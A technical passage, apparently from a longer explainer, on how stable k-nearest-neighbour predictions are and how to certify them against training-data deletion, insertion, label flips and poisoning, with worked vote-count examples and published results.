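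In the last column the two effects nearly cancel. Every possible vote count is equally likely there, so one label leads by a single vote in 2/(k + 1) of cases. In those cases, deleting any of the (k + 1)/2 neighbours with the leading label changes the prediction if the next-nearest example has the losing label, which happens a little under half the time. A larger k therefore reduces leave-one-out instability when most inputs have a clear local majority, but may not when many lie near a boundary.

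A larger k has a more consistent benefit when the whole training set changes. In *Stabilized Nearest Neighbor Classifier and Its Statistical Properties*, Sun, Qiao and Cheng (2014) define classification instability as the probability that two classifiers, trained on independent samples of the same size, give a random input different labels. They prove that for k-NN this probability is approximately B/√k in large samples, where B depends on the data. In their example of two overlapping bell-shaped classes in two dimensions, B is about 0.29, so the two classifiers would disagree on about 5.9 per cent of inputs with k = 25 and 2.9 per cent with k = 100.

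These rates are much higher than k/n_T because all k votes come from new data. The share of votes for a label then varies by on the order of 1/√k, so the predicted label is likely to change only for inputs whose local split is within roughly 1/√k of 50–50.

### Training points are different

The k/n_T bound fails when x is itself the deleted training example. Every training example is its own nearest neighbour, so deleting it always changes the set of neighbours.

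Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, distinguish out-of-sample from in-sample stability. The first concerns how deleting a training example changes the prediction for a new point, and the second concerns how it changes the prediction for the deleted example itself. For k-NN, a random training example is among the k nearest to an independent new point with probability k/n_T, but it is among its own k nearest with probability 1.

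With k = 1, deleting a training example changes the prediction at that example's location whenever the nearest remaining example has a different label. If one label in ten is wrong in every region, this happens about 18 per cent of the time, however large the training set is. At a new point, however, the chance that a random deletion changes the prediction is at most 1/n_T, where n_T is the number of training examples.

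Barber and colleagues needed the distinction for numerical predictions, where k-NN returns the average of the neighbours' values and the user wants an interval likely to contain the true value. One method, the jackknife, sets the interval's width from leave-one-out errors. They prove that for k-NN a nominal 90 per cent interval contains the true value with probability at least 90 per cent minus 2√(k/n_T). With 10,000 examples and k = 5, that lower bound is 85.5 per cent. Setting the width from errors on the training points themselves would be a mistake, because with k = 1 the interval would have no width.

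### An experiment on causes of death

In *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026) measured leave-one-out instability on held-out inputs for nine classifiers, including k-NN. Their data were verbal autopsies from India, Mexico, Tanzania and the Philippines. Verbal autopsies are structured interviews with relatives or carers about a dead person's symptoms and medical history, which health workers use to assign causes of death where full autopsies are rare. The researchers grouped the causes into cancers, cardiovascular disease, external injuries, infectious diseases and other. They trained the classifiers on 6,115 records and tested them on 1,726 from Dar es Salaam.

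The experiment tested two methods meant to make predictions more stable, subbagging and the inflated argmax. Subbagging trains the classifier on many random subsets of the data, called bags, and averages the label probabilities. The experiment used 500 bags, each with half the training examples. The inflated argmax returns more than one label when the top probabilities are nearly equal.

Once a classifier can return a set of labels, there are several ways to say how much a prediction has changed. If S is the set before a deletion and S′ the set after it, the three measures are:

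- disjoint: 1 if S and S′ have no label in common, otherwise 0
- overlap: 1 − |S ∩ S′| / min(|S|, |S′|)
- Jaccard: 1 − |S ∩ S′| / |S ∪ S′|

| Change | Disjoint | Overlap | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} to {B} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {A} to {A, B} | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| {A, B} to {B, C} | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

For single labels, all three simply record whether the label changed. Edelhertz and colleagues recommend the overlap measure in most cases, because it does not penalise a set merely for gaining a label. They averaged it over 500 single deletions for each test input, and then reported the mean and the maximum over all the inputs. For k-NN they set k = 5, standardised the features and gave closer neighbours more weight in the vote. The results were as follows:

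| Method | Correct single label | Correct label in the set | Average set size | Mean instability | Maximum instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 38.5% | 38.5% | 1.000 | below 0.0005 | 0.284 |
| k-NN with subbagging | 39.5% | 39.5% | 1.000 | 0.019 | 0.976 |
| k-NN with inflated argmax | 33.6% | 43.2% | 1.215 | below 0.0005 | 0.223 |
| k-NN with both | 36.8% | 42.1% | 1.114 | below 0.0005 | 0.028 |

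Of the nine classifiers, plain k-NN was one of the most stable on average and the least accurate. Its mean instability agrees with the elementary bound of 5/6,115, or about 0.0008.

The maximum instability of 0.284 means that 142 of the 500 deletions changed the label of one test input, but losing one of its five nearest neighbours can explain at most five of those changes. Edelhertz and colleagues do not explain this figure, but the standardisation may be responsible. It divides each feature by its standard deviation in the training set, so if it is redone after each deletion, every distance changes slightly. With five labels and k = 5, a vote can split two, two and one, and the distance weights then decide between the leading labels. A tiny change in distances could change the result. Ties in distance are another possible cause. In either case, a guarantee for k-NN on these data would have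 to treat the scaling and the tie rule as part of the procedure L.

The low mean is also weak evidence of whether individual predictions are stable for n = 1. A random sample of 500 deletions out of 6,115 includes none of an input's five nearest neighbours about 65 per cent of the time. For those inputs, the experiment included none of the deletions most likely to change the prediction.

### Why subbagging can destabilise k-NN

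Subbagging cut the mean instability of the two unstable classifiers, from 0.155 to 0.011 for a small neural network and from 0.159 to 0.003 for gradient-boosted trees. It raised the mean instability of the seven classifiers that were already stable, and k-NN then had the highest mean of the seven. The maximum instability for k-NN rose to 0.976, meaning that for one test input, 488 of the 500 deletions changed the predicted label.

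Edelhertz and colleagues attribute the harm to the random choice of bags. Each bag leaves out half of the training data, a far bigger change than a single deletion, so predictions can differ a lot between bags. With a finite number of bags, these differences do not average out completely. To check this, they repeated the subbagging of naive Bayes, another stable classifier, without deleting anything, and the instability was almost the same as with deletions. Increasing the number of bags from 500 to 2,500 did not help the least stable input, whose instability went from 0.980 to 0.985.

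When 1-nearest-neighbour is subbagged with half of the data in each bag, the nearest example to x decides the prediction in half of the bags, the second nearest in about a quarter, the third in about an eighth, and so on. Suppose the nearest example is an A, the next eight are Bs and the tenth is an A. Then A's true share of the bags is between 50.1 and 50.2 per cent. With 500 random bags, the observed share typically varies by about 2.2 percentage points, so each new set of bags is almost equally likely to predict A or B. Without subbagging, deleting one example changes this prediction only if it is the nearest one.

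This noise is avoidable for k-NN. The weights in the example, a half, a quarter and an eighth, follow from the bag size, so a program can compute the weighted vote without drawing any bags. Similar counting gives the weights for larger k if all k votes in a bag count equally.

Bagging can still improve stability when the whole training set changes. Sun and colleagues compared k-NN with a vote of 1-NN classifiers, each trained on a bag much smaller than the training set, choosing k and the bag size for accuracy. In large samples, the bagged classifier has lower classification instability than k-NN when there are more than two features. The two are equally stable with two features, and the bagged classifier is about 8 per cent less stable with one.

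The effect of subbagging can also depend on how much of the training data changes at once. For a decision tree, Edelhertz and colleagues found that subbagging raised mean instability from 0.002 to 0.013 when they deleted a single training example, but lowered it from 0.317 to 0.125 when they replaced the training set with a random resample of itself.

### Returning more than one label

Averaging makes the probabilities steadier, but a classifier that must choose one label can still switch when two probabilities are almost equal. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, therefore let it return a set of labels. Let w be the list of label probabilities and choose a tolerance ε. For each label j, let R_j be the region in which j wins by at least ε/√2:

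R_j = {v : v_j ≥ v_l + ε/√2 for every other label l}.

The inflated argmax returns every label j for which the Euclidean distance from w to R_j is less than ε, meaning that a small shift in the probabilities would make j the most probable label by a clear margin. The most probable label is always in the set.

With two labels, the rule returns both if their probabilities differ by less than ε/√2, and only the more probable one otherwise. For ε = 0.05 the threshold is about 0.035, so the rule returns both labels for probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, but only one for 0.53 and 0.47.

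Soloff and colleagues prove that if two lists of probabilities are less than ε apart, the sets they produce share at least one label. In plain k-NN with equal votes, deleting one training example changes at most one vote, which moves the vote shares by at most √2/k. An ε slightly above √2/k therefore guarantees that the sets before and after any single deletion share a label, even without bagging. For k = 5 and two labels, the user gets one label after a 4–1 or 5–0 vote, but both labels, and so no definite answer, after any 3–2 vote.

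For classifiers without this kind of built-in stability, Soloff and colleagues combine the inflated argmax with subbagging. If a program could average over every possible bag of half the data, the sets before and after a deletion would have no label in common for at most a fraction

(1 − 1/L) / (ε²(n_T − 1))

of the single deletions, where L here is the number of labels. This holds for any base classifier and any data. With the size of the verbal autopsy data and ε = 0.05, the fraction is 5.2 per cent. That is useful for a neural network but about 64 times weaker than the 5/6,115 that plain k-NN already has if the scaling is fixed. With only 500 bags, the extra allowance for random variation pushes the bound above 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing.

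In practice, combining subbagging with the inflated argmax does much better than that. Soloff and colleagues tested the combination with a neural network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images with 60,000 training examples. With subbagging alone, the least stable test image had an instability of 0.966. Adding the inflated argmax reduced this to zero across the 500 deletions they sampled, and images received 1.018 labels on average. The share of images given a single, correct label fell from 89.3 to 88.6 per cent. Training all the models for the experiment took four hours on ten processors.

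On the verbal autopsy data, the combination had a maximum instability of 0.028 with k-NN, well below that of plain k-NN. The share of deaths with a correct single label was 1.7 points lower than for plain k-NN, but the share with the correct cause in the set was 3.6 points higher. The apparent gain in stability also depends on the measure. For the small neural network, the same combination had a maximum instability of 0.002 on the disjoint measure, 0.022 on the overlap measure and 0.493 on the Jaccard measure. For the input that produced the Jaccard maximum, the sets often changed but usually kept a label in common.

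### Weighting the neighbours for stability

Sun and colleagues keep a single label and change the weights of the votes instead. If the i-th nearest neighbour has weight w_i and the weights add up to 1, they prove that classification instability in large samples is proportional to

√(w_1² + w_2² + … ).

Spreading the vote over more neighbours lowers this sum, but it also brings in examples that are farther away and may follow a different pattern. The stabilised nearest-neighbour classifier, for two labels, chooses the weights that minimise the excess error (the error beyond that of the best possible rule) plus a penalty on the square of the instability.

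The resulting weights fall with rank and reach zero after some number k* of neighbours. With two features and k* = 5, they are 0.36, 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04. A heavier penalty increases k*. At the extreme, every training example has an equal vote, so the classifier is very stable but of little use because it always returns the most common label.

To set the penalty, the program divides the training data into five parts. It trains one classifier on two parts and another on two others, then measures their error rate and how often they disagree on the fifth. After repeating this for each part, the program keeps the most accurate tenth of the candidate penalties and picks the one with the least disagreement. Tuning takes about as long as it does for ordinary k-NN.

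The gain in stability can be modest. In the example with two bell-shaped classes and 500 training examples, the stabilised classifier had an instability of 0.079, against 0.086 for the classifier with weights chosen purely for accuracy. Their error rates were 21.5 and 21.6 per cent. In a simulation with ten features, however, k-NN, bagged 1-NN and the accuracy-weighted classifier were all at least five times as unstable as the stabilised classifier. The stabilised classifier also had the lowest instability on four real datasets (breast cancer diagnosis, credit applications, survival after surgery and heart scans), and its error rate on them did not differ significantly from that of the accuracy-weighted classifier.

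In theory, the extra stability comes with some loss of accuracy. For the two-class example, the large-sample formulas give 8 per cent less instability and 3 per cent more excess error. The method is also designed to reduce disagreement between whole samples, not to protect against a deliberate deletion. With k* = 5 and the weights above, the nearest example has 36 per cent of the vote, compared with 20 per cent in plain 5-NN, so an attacker who can delete only one example may gain more by removing it.

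## Certifying a prediction by counting votes when k is fixed

Even when predictions are stable on average, a few specific changes to the training data might overturn a particular prediction, and an attacker looks for those changes. When k is fixed, a program can find the worst case by counting labels in the sorted list of neighbours, without trying any altered training sets.

We sort the training examples by distance from x and write c_l(m) for how many of the m nearest have label l. Let y be the winning label. The vote margin is y's votes minus the runner-up's. For now, we assume that y loses any tie. For each kind of change, we want the smallest number of changes, i, that gives another label l at least as many votes as y. The prediction is stable for every budget below that number.

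In the example for this section, k = 5 and the labels in order of distance are

A A B A A A B B A.

The first five examples vote, so A wins by four votes to one, a margin of three.

### Deletions

After i deletions, the voters are always the original k + i nearest examples with some i of them left out. Label y therefore keeps at least c_y(k + i) − i votes, and l gets at most c_l(k + i). Deleting i examples labelled y reaches both limits at once, so no other choice of i deletions helps l more. Label l can catch up with y exactly when

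c_y(k + i) − i ≤ c_l(k + i).

A program can find the smallest such i in one pass through the list. It starts with y's lead over l among the k nearest and moves outwards, allowing one more deletion for each example it passes. If the next example has label y, the lead stays the same, because the extra deletion cancels the new vote. If it has label l, the lead shrinks by two. If it has any other label, the lead shrinks by one. The lead never grows, so the first point at which it is zero or less gives the smallest number of deletions.

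In the example, A starts with a lead of three. The first deletion leaves the lead unchanged because the sixth-nearest example, which replaces the deleted A, is also an A. The seventh and eighth are Bs, so the second deletion cuts the lead to one and the third cuts it to minus one. Overturning the prediction therefore takes three deletions, which can be any three of the five As among the eight nearest examples.

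Li and colleagues also prove that if i deletions are enough, so is any larger number. They use this monotonicity to find the smallest such i by binary search. For a budget of 180 deletions on MNIST, this takes 8 checks instead of 180.

With three or more labels, the program has to track y's lead over each rival, because the runner-up is not always the label that can overtake y with the fewest deletions. Suppose k = 7, the votes are four for A, two for B and one for C, and the next two nearest examples are both labelled C. Deleting two As leaves two votes for A, two for B and three for C, so C wins even though it started in third place.

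### Insertions, label flips and replacements

An inserted example does the most damage if it has label l and lies closer to x than any existing example. Each such insertion adds a vote for l and pushes out the farthest remaining voter. After i insertions, only the k − i nearest of the original examples still vote, so l catches up when

c_y(k − i) ≤ c_l(k − i) + i.

A label flip turns a vote for y into a vote for l. A free replacement can do the same by removing a voter labelled y and putting an example labelled l at x. It can do no more than that, because i replacements change at most i of the k voters. For both, the condition is

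c_y(k) − i ≤ c_l(k) + i.

The table gives the votes for A and B in the example after the most damaging changes of each kind.

| Number of changes | Deletions | Insertions | Flips or replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4–1 | 4–1 | 4–1 |
| 1 | 4–1 | 3–2 | 3–2 |
| 2 | 3–2 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| 3 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 1–4 |

The prediction is stable for n = 2 under deletion, but only for n = 1 under the other changes.

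With two labels and an odd k, these numbers are simple to read from the list. Overturning a margin of m takes q = (m + 1)/2 flips. The number of deletions needed is the number of examples counted outwards from the (k + 1)th until q with the losing label have appeared. The number of insertions needed is the number counted inwards from the k-th until q with the winning label have appeared. Here q = 2. Counting outwards passes A, B and B, so overturning the prediction takes three deletions. Counting inwards passes A and A, so it takes two insertions.

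The labels just outside the vote therefore determine how many deletions a prediction can withstand, and the labels of the farthest voters determine how many insertions it can withstand. One insertion could not change the mail filter's prediction with k = 3 because the farthest voter was already a legitimate message.

For odd k, (k + 1)/2 insertions, flips or replacements are always enough to overturn a prediction, because the new or relabelled examples can all have one other label and so hold a majority of the votes. The number of deletions needed has no such limit. If the next thousand nearest examples all have the winning label, a thousand deletions cannot change the prediction, even when the vote is close.

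### How ties shift the thresholds

The conditions above assume that y loses ties. If the classifier breaks ties in favour of y, l needs one more vote, and each ≤ becomes <. With two labels and an odd k, ties cannot occur, so the tie-breaking rule makes no difference in the example. It can matter with three labels. If A has three votes and B and C have one each, flipping one A to B leaves A and B tied at two votes each. That flip changes the prediction if B wins ties against A, but otherwise two flips are needed.

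For flips and replacements, the tie rule changes the required number by at most one, but for deletions it can make a much larger difference. Suppose A and B are tied after some deletions, A wins ties, and the next ten nearest examples are all As. Each further deletion of an A brings in another A, so B takes the lead only when an example with a different label arrives.

Ties in distance need a fixed rule too, because the counting argument assumes that i changes alter at most i votes. Suppose ten examples are equally far from x and only three places remain among the k neighbours. If the classifier fills those places at random, all three voters could be different after a single edit elsewhere in the training set. Jia and colleagues prevent this with a hash order, although in their experiments they ranked the examples by position in the dataset.

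### One certificate for every kind of change

Jia and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers any mixture of modified, added and removed examples. Let a and b be the labels with the most and second most votes, s_a and s_b. Let t be 1 if the tie rule favours a over b, and 0 otherwise. Then the prediction stays the same for every training set that differs from the original by at most

⌈(s_a − s_b + t)/2⌉ − 1

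changes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The proof takes two steps. With e changes, at most e of the k voters differ, so no label gains or loses more than e votes. The lead of a over b therefore shrinks by at most 2e, and the formula gives the largest e for which a still wins.

In the example, s_a − s_b = 3, so the formula certifies one change under either tie rule. This cannot be improved for replacements, because two replacements can overturn the prediction. Any two deletions leave the prediction unchanged, so the formula is conservative for deletions. This is because the proof allows for a B taking the place of every deleted A, while in the example the first to move up is another A.

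The gap can be large. Li and colleagues tested this certificate against deletions on several datasets and compared it with their 2023 program, which also allows for changes in k.

| Dataset and budget | Certified by Jia and colleagues' formula | Shown stable under deletion by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, n = 16 | 0% | 80% |
| MNIST, n = 180 | 61.9% | 75% |
| CIFAR10, n = 150 | 10% | 36% |

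The comparison is somewhat unfair because the formula also covers insertions and replacements. On Digits, the formula cannot certify 16 changes unless k is at least 32, even if every neighbour agrees. For a user concerned only with deletions, the exact count takes just as little computation and certifies more.

### Comparison with bagging and Deep Partition Aggregation

Other certificates against poisoning create a vote by training many classifiers on parts of the data. Bagging trains each one on a random sample of the training examples. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) uses a hash to divide the training set into separate parts and trains one classifier on each. The prediction is safe if the classifiers trained on poisoned examples are too few to change the majority.

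Jia and colleagues compared both methods with k-NN on MNIST and on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes. They used k = 5,000, Manhattan distance, and features that describe the directions of edges in each part of an image. They tuned the other methods so that all the methods had similar accuracy without poisoning. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which a method provably returns the correct label despite a given number of changes.

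k-NN outperformed both rivals. Jia and colleagues give as one reason that a poisoned example corrupts only one vote in k-NN. In DPA, modifying an example can corrupt two, because the example may leave one part and join another. In bagging, it can corrupt every classifier whose sample included the example. Their settings imply the following shares of the vote for each modified example:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
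|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Bagging | about 0.03% | about 0.6% |
| DPA | 0.08% | 0.4% |

These shares are only part of the comparison, because the methods' margins also differ in size. But the shares explain why DPA reaches its limit so early. With 2,500 classifiers on MNIST, it cannot certify more than about 625 modified examples even when all the classifiers agree.

The most detailed MNIST result is for a variant of k-NN called radius nearest neighbours, which counts the votes of every training example within a fixed distance of the input. With 1,000 poisoned examples, its certified accuracy was 22.9 percentage points higher than bagging's and 40.8 points higher than DPA's. DPA cannot certify any predictions at that level of poisoning, so the radius method must have scored about 41 per cent and bagging about 18 per cent. Analysing several test inputs together accounted for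 15 of the radius method's 41 points.

The certificate also covers backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants training examples with a visual trigger so that any input with the same trigger gets a chosen label. The vote count is valid for any input, including one that contains the trigger. When Jia and colleagues put a white square in the corner of each test image, certified accuracy stayed similar because the square rarely changed the prediction of a classifier trained on clean data.

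Bagging and DPA have improved since that first comparison. *Run-Off Election* (2023) strengthens the DPA certificate by adding a second round in which every classifier votes for one of the two leading labels. This tends to widen the winner's lead. Plain k-NN has no obvious equivalent, because a neighbour with a third label can't be counted as a vote for either of the leading two.

### The price of a large k

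k-NN can certify n arbitrary replacements only if it has more than about 2n voters. If a share p of the neighbours has the winning label and the rest have one other label, the certificate covers roughly (p − ½)k changes. With an 80–20 split, that is about 30 changes for k = 100 and 1,500 for k = 5,000.

However, the split rarely stays the same as k grows, because the extra voters are farther from the input. On CIFAR10, k = 5,000 equals the number of training images in each class, so a unanimous vote would require every image of one class to be closer to the input than any image of another class. On both datasets, Jia and colleagues found that a smaller k gave higher accuracy without poisoning but made certified accuracy fall faster as the number of poisoned examples rose.

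Someone who needs protection only against deletions can avoid much of this drawback. A small k can still give a large deletion threshold if most of the examples beyond the first k share the winning label.

### Better features, and the need to trust them

Better features improve the trade-off by placing images of the same kind of object closer together. Jia and colleagues repeated the CIFAR10 experiment with features from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. With 500 poisoned examples and k = 5,000, k-NN's certified accuracy rose by 43.0 percentage points.

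That result assumes that nobody has tampered with CLIP. Jia and colleagues used simple edge features in their main experiments because an attacker might have poisoned a pre-trained model. Wang, Zou and Jia (2024), in *FCert*, make the same assumption of a trusted model. They point out that known targeted attacks on such models can alter the features of only a few chosen inputs, whereas their guarantee is meant to cover accuracy over many inputs. This helps little when someone relies on a single prediction, because its input may be one of those the attacker chose.

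The features must also stay fixed when the training set changes. If an engineer trains the feature extractor on the same examples that vote, deleting one of them and retraining could shift every distance. One change could then replace many of the voting neighbours, and the counting argument would fail. A feature extractor trained separately, such as CLIP, avoids this problem.

### Finding the deletions that overturn a prediction

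The deletion count can also help people contest a decision. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, train a neural network on text, then use its internal representation of each training example as the features for k-NN, which makes the prediction. They can then show a user which training examples the decision depends on, and which would have to be removed to change it.

Their search for k-NN is greedy:

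1. Sort all the training examples by distance from the input.
2. Delete the nearest remaining example that has the predicted label.
3. Take a new vote among the k nearest remaining examples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predicted label changes.

With k = 5, the search took under a second per test input and always found a set of deletions that changed the prediction. The median number of deletions was 211 on ToxiGen, which has 6,980 training statements labelled as toxic or benign. It was 77.5 on e-SNLI, which has 549,361 training pairs of sentences labelled by how they are logically related.

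Two earlier methods, which use logistic regression instead of k-NN, did much worse, changing the prediction for about 27 per cent of ToxiGen inputs and under 0.4 per cent of e-SNLI inputs. Su and colleagues suspect that the uneven mix of labels in ToxiGen caused the poor results there, and note that the methods were designed for two labels, while e-SNLI has more.

Su and colleagues say that none of the methods they discuss guarantees a smallest possible set, but their own method does for k-NN with equal votes, fixed features and a fixed tie rule. As long as the predicted label y is winning, the nearest remaining example with that label must be among the voters. So after i steps, the program has deleted i examples labelled y from the k + i nearest, which is the most damaging choice. The set is usually not unique. In the A and B example, there are ten choices.

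The medians therefore give exact deletion thresholds for these features. About half of the ToxiGen predictions stay the same after the deletion of any 210 examples, or 3 per cent of the training data. Yet with k = 5, flipping three labels can change any of these predictions, and the formula for arbitrary changes can never certify a prediction against more than two changes.

These thresholds apply only to the k-NN step. Su and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the full training set and kept its features fixed during the deletions. If the developers honoured 200 removal requests by also retraining the network, the neighbours could change in ways the count does not cover.

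### Votes of unequal weight

Many implementations give closer neighbours more weight, so the number of votes alone no longer determines the prediction. With two labels, the vote-counting argument needs only a small change to certify these weighted predictions against label flips. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) proves the result for a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two labels with a boundary, under a setting that makes its prediction a weighted sum of the training labels.

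The vote margin S is the total weight of the examples that support the prediction minus the total weight of those that oppose it. Flipping the label of a supporting example with weight a lowers S by 2a, so the prediction changes once the flipped weights add up to more than S/2. Flipping the examples with the largest supporting weights first takes the fewest flips.

The same rule works for weighted k-NN because flipping a label does not move any example. The stabilised classifier from the previous section has weights 0.36, 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04. With the labels A A B A A, A leads B by 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Flipping the nearest example's label is enough to change the prediction, because its weight of 0.36 is more than half that lead. With equal votes, changing the same prediction takes two flips.

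This shortcut depends on the weights staying the same when the labels change. Most learning methods produce different weights when trained on different labels. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that finding a prediction's robustness to label changes is NP-complete for linear classifiers, so it uses approximations. For k-NN with a fixed k, sorting the neighbours and counting their labels gives the exact answer.

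### Using distances as well as votes

Counting votes ignores the neighbours' distances, which can be useful when there are few training examples. FCert, the method of Wang, Zou and Jia, is designed for tasks with only a few examples per class. For each class, it measures the distance from the input to every example, discards equal numbers of the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest. It then predicts the class with the smallest average.

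Suppose there are five examples in each of two classes, at these distances from the input:

- A: 1, 2, 3, 7, 8
- B: 4, 5, 9, 10, 11

With k = 5, k-NN predicts A by three votes to two, and one replacement can change that. If FCert discards the two largest and two smallest distances in each class, it compares the middle values, 3 for A and 9 for B. One replacement in A can raise its middle value to 7 at most, and one in B can lower its middle value to 5 at most. A's middle value is still the smaller one in either case, so FCert certifies the prediction against one replacement. Two replacements, one in each class, could change the prediction by raising A's middle value to 7 and lowering B's to 5.

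Wang, Zou and Jia prove that this certificate is tight, meaning that one more change can always produce a different label or a tie. In their experiments with features from CLIP and Meta's DINOv2, FCert outperformed k-NN, bagging and DPA, and took about as long as k-NN. The guarantee assumes that every class keeps the same number of examples, so it does not cover an attacker who adds examples freely. The user can enforce this assumption by choosing how many examples to collect for each class.

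*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) extends FCert to models that represent images and text in the same space. Its method, LeFCert, also measures how close the input is to a written description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The table shows results with five classes and ten training images per class. The first column gives accuracy with no poisoned images, and the others give certified accuracy with three.

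| Method | CIFAR-FS, no changes | CIFAR-FS | tieredImageNet | CUB200-2011 (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 80% | 48% | 56% | 46% |
| DPA | 88% | 60% | 66% | 66% |
| FCert | 88% | 72% | 70% | 66% |
| LeFCert | 98% | 96% | 92% | 84% |

Each figure comes from only 50 test images, so small differences mean little, but LeFCert's lead over k-NN is large on all three datasets. With five poisoned images, which is half the examples in a class, none of the four methods certified any predictions.

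LeFCert outperforms FCert because it uses written descriptions, which the attacker cannot change because they are outside the training set. A classifier that used only the descriptions would ignore the training images, so its predictions would be stable under any change to them. Lai and colleagues compare LeFCert with k-NN, DPA and FCert, but not with such a classifier, so it is unclear how much the training images contribute to LeFCert's certified accuracy.

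A version of LeFCert also certifies predictions against an attacker who can alter a limited number of stored images, each only slightly. It adds random noise to the images and then removes it with a second model. On tieredImageNet, its certified accuracy was 48 per cent with seven altered images and 74 per cent with three. Plain LeFCert reaches 92 per cent with three, even against alterations of any size, so the noise makes the certificate worse when few images are at risk.

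## Guarantees for a whole test set

Each guarantee so far covers one prediction. Anyone who runs a classifier on thousands of inputs will also want to know how much a few changes to the training data could lower its overall accuracy. Counting the predictions that are individually stable gives a safe answer, but it can be far too pessimistic.

In one example, a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier is tested on 100 inputs that lie far apart. Each input's two nearest training examples have the correct label, and the third nearest has a wrong one. Deleting an input's two nearest examples overturns its prediction, so none of the 100 predictions is stable under n = 2 deletions. But no two inputs share either of these neighbours, so deleting any two training examples overturns at most one prediction and leaves at least 99 correct.

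*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch et al., 2024) points out that developers usually train a model once and then use it on many inputs. An attacker who corrupts the training data must therefore choose one set of changes to work against all of them. An attacker who alters the test inputs doesn't have this problem, because each input can be altered separately.

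### Certified accuracy

Jia and colleagues define certified accuracy as the worst accuracy that any allowed change to the training data can cause:

CA(n) = the minimum, over all T′ in N_n(T), of the share of test inputs (x, y) for which L(T′)(x) = y.

CA(n) is calculated using a single altered training set T′ for the whole test set. Checking the inputs separately allows a different worst-case T′ for each one, so the share of predictions that are correct and individually stable is a lower bound on CA(n). In the example above, this lower bound is 0 per cent, while CA(2) is 99 per cent. The certified accuracies for k-NN in the previous section are lower bounds of this kind.

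A high certified accuracy does not show which predictions will stay correct. Even if it is 99 per cent, someone whose loan application depends on one of the 100 predictions still needs a guarantee for that prediction.

### The radius-neighbour classifier

Jia and colleagues found a better lower bound for the radius-neighbour classifier, a variant of k-NN in which every training example within distance r of the input votes. The number of votes therefore varies between inputs and may be zero in a sparse region.

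Edits to the training data have simpler effects on this classifier than on k-NN. Deleting an example within distance r removes one vote, and no other example takes its place. Inserting an example within that distance adds one vote without removing another.

The choice of r involves the same trade-off between accuracy without poisoning and robustness to it as the choice of k.

### Certifying several inputs together

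The joint certificate applies to a group of test inputs whose predicted labels are all different. At worst, an attacker with a budget of n replaces n training examples, which removes n votes and adds n new ones.

An added example may lie within distance r of every input in the group, so it can give a rival label one more vote at all of them. To allow for this, the certificate adds n votes to the runner-up's count at every input. A removed example has only one label, and the inputs in the group all have different predicted labels, so removing it can take a vote away from the predicted label of at most one input.

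Let g be an input's vote margin, plus 1 if the predicted label wins ties with the runner-up. Even if the runner-up gains n votes, the attacker must still remove at least g − n examples with the predicted label to change the prediction. The attacker can remove a total of n examples across the whole group.

Suppose n = 10 and the classifier has correctly labelled three images as 1, 4 and 7, with the following margins. Each predicted label loses any tie with another label.

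| Predicted label | Margin | Replacements needed to overturn it alone | Removals needed after 10 added votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 6 |
| 7 | 13 | 7 | 3 |

Ten replacements are enough to overturn any one of these three predictions, so none has an individual guarantee. Overturning the two that need the fewest removals takes 3 + 6 = 9, which is within the limit of ten, but overturning all three would take 17. At least one prediction therefore stays correct, and the certified accuracy for the group is at least one third.

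The true figure may be higher. The runner-up can gain ten votes at all three images only if the ten new examples lie within distance r of all three and have a label, such as 9, that is the runner-up at each. If the new examples are 4s instead, they strengthen the second prediction. The certificate does not account for the distance or label requirement.

The joint certificate improves on separate ones only in how it handles removals. It assumes that every insertion counts against every input, so it is no better than separate certificates if an attacker can only insert examples.

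### How to group the test inputs

To cover a whole test set, a program divides it into groups, finds how many predictions are guaranteed to stay correct in each, and adds the results. With ten labels, as on MNIST, a group can contain at most ten inputs. The total is still pessimistic, because the calculation lets the attacker use the maximum number of training-data changes against every group at once.

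The division affects the result. The simplest method assigns inputs to groups at random. Jia and colleagues do better with a method called ISLAND, which first sets aside the inputs that grouping cannot help:

- If the prediction is wrong, or g is at most n, no group can provide a guarantee.
- If g is more than 2n, the prediction is already stable on its own.

Only correct predictions with g between n and 2n remain. ISLAND repeatedly forms a group from these by taking, for each label, the remaining input with the largest g.

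This puts strong predictions together. Suppose n = 10 and there are two images labelled 1 and two labelled 4. For each label, overturning one image's prediction takes 8 removals and overturning the other's takes 1. Grouping the two strong predictions guarantees that at least one of them stays unchanged, because overturning both would take 16 removals. If each strong prediction is grouped with a weak one, overturning both predictions in a group takes only 9 removals, so neither group has a guarantee.

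The rule does not always give the best guarantee. If the numbers are 6 and 5 instead of 8 and 1, ISLAND forms one group that needs 12 removals and another that needs 10, so it guarantees only one correct prediction. Mixing the 6s and 5s gives two groups that need 11 removals each, which guarantees two correct predictions. Jia and colleagues list better grouping methods as future work.

On MNIST with 1,000 poisoned examples, the radius-neighbour classifier reached 41% certified accuracy, and 15 of those percentage points came from joint certification. At this budget, an individual guarantee requires a margin of about 2,000 votes. The guarantees that joint certification adds are for predictions with margins between 1,000 and 2,000 votes. Grouping with ISLAND gave higher certified accuracy than random grouping.

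### Why the argument fails for k-NN

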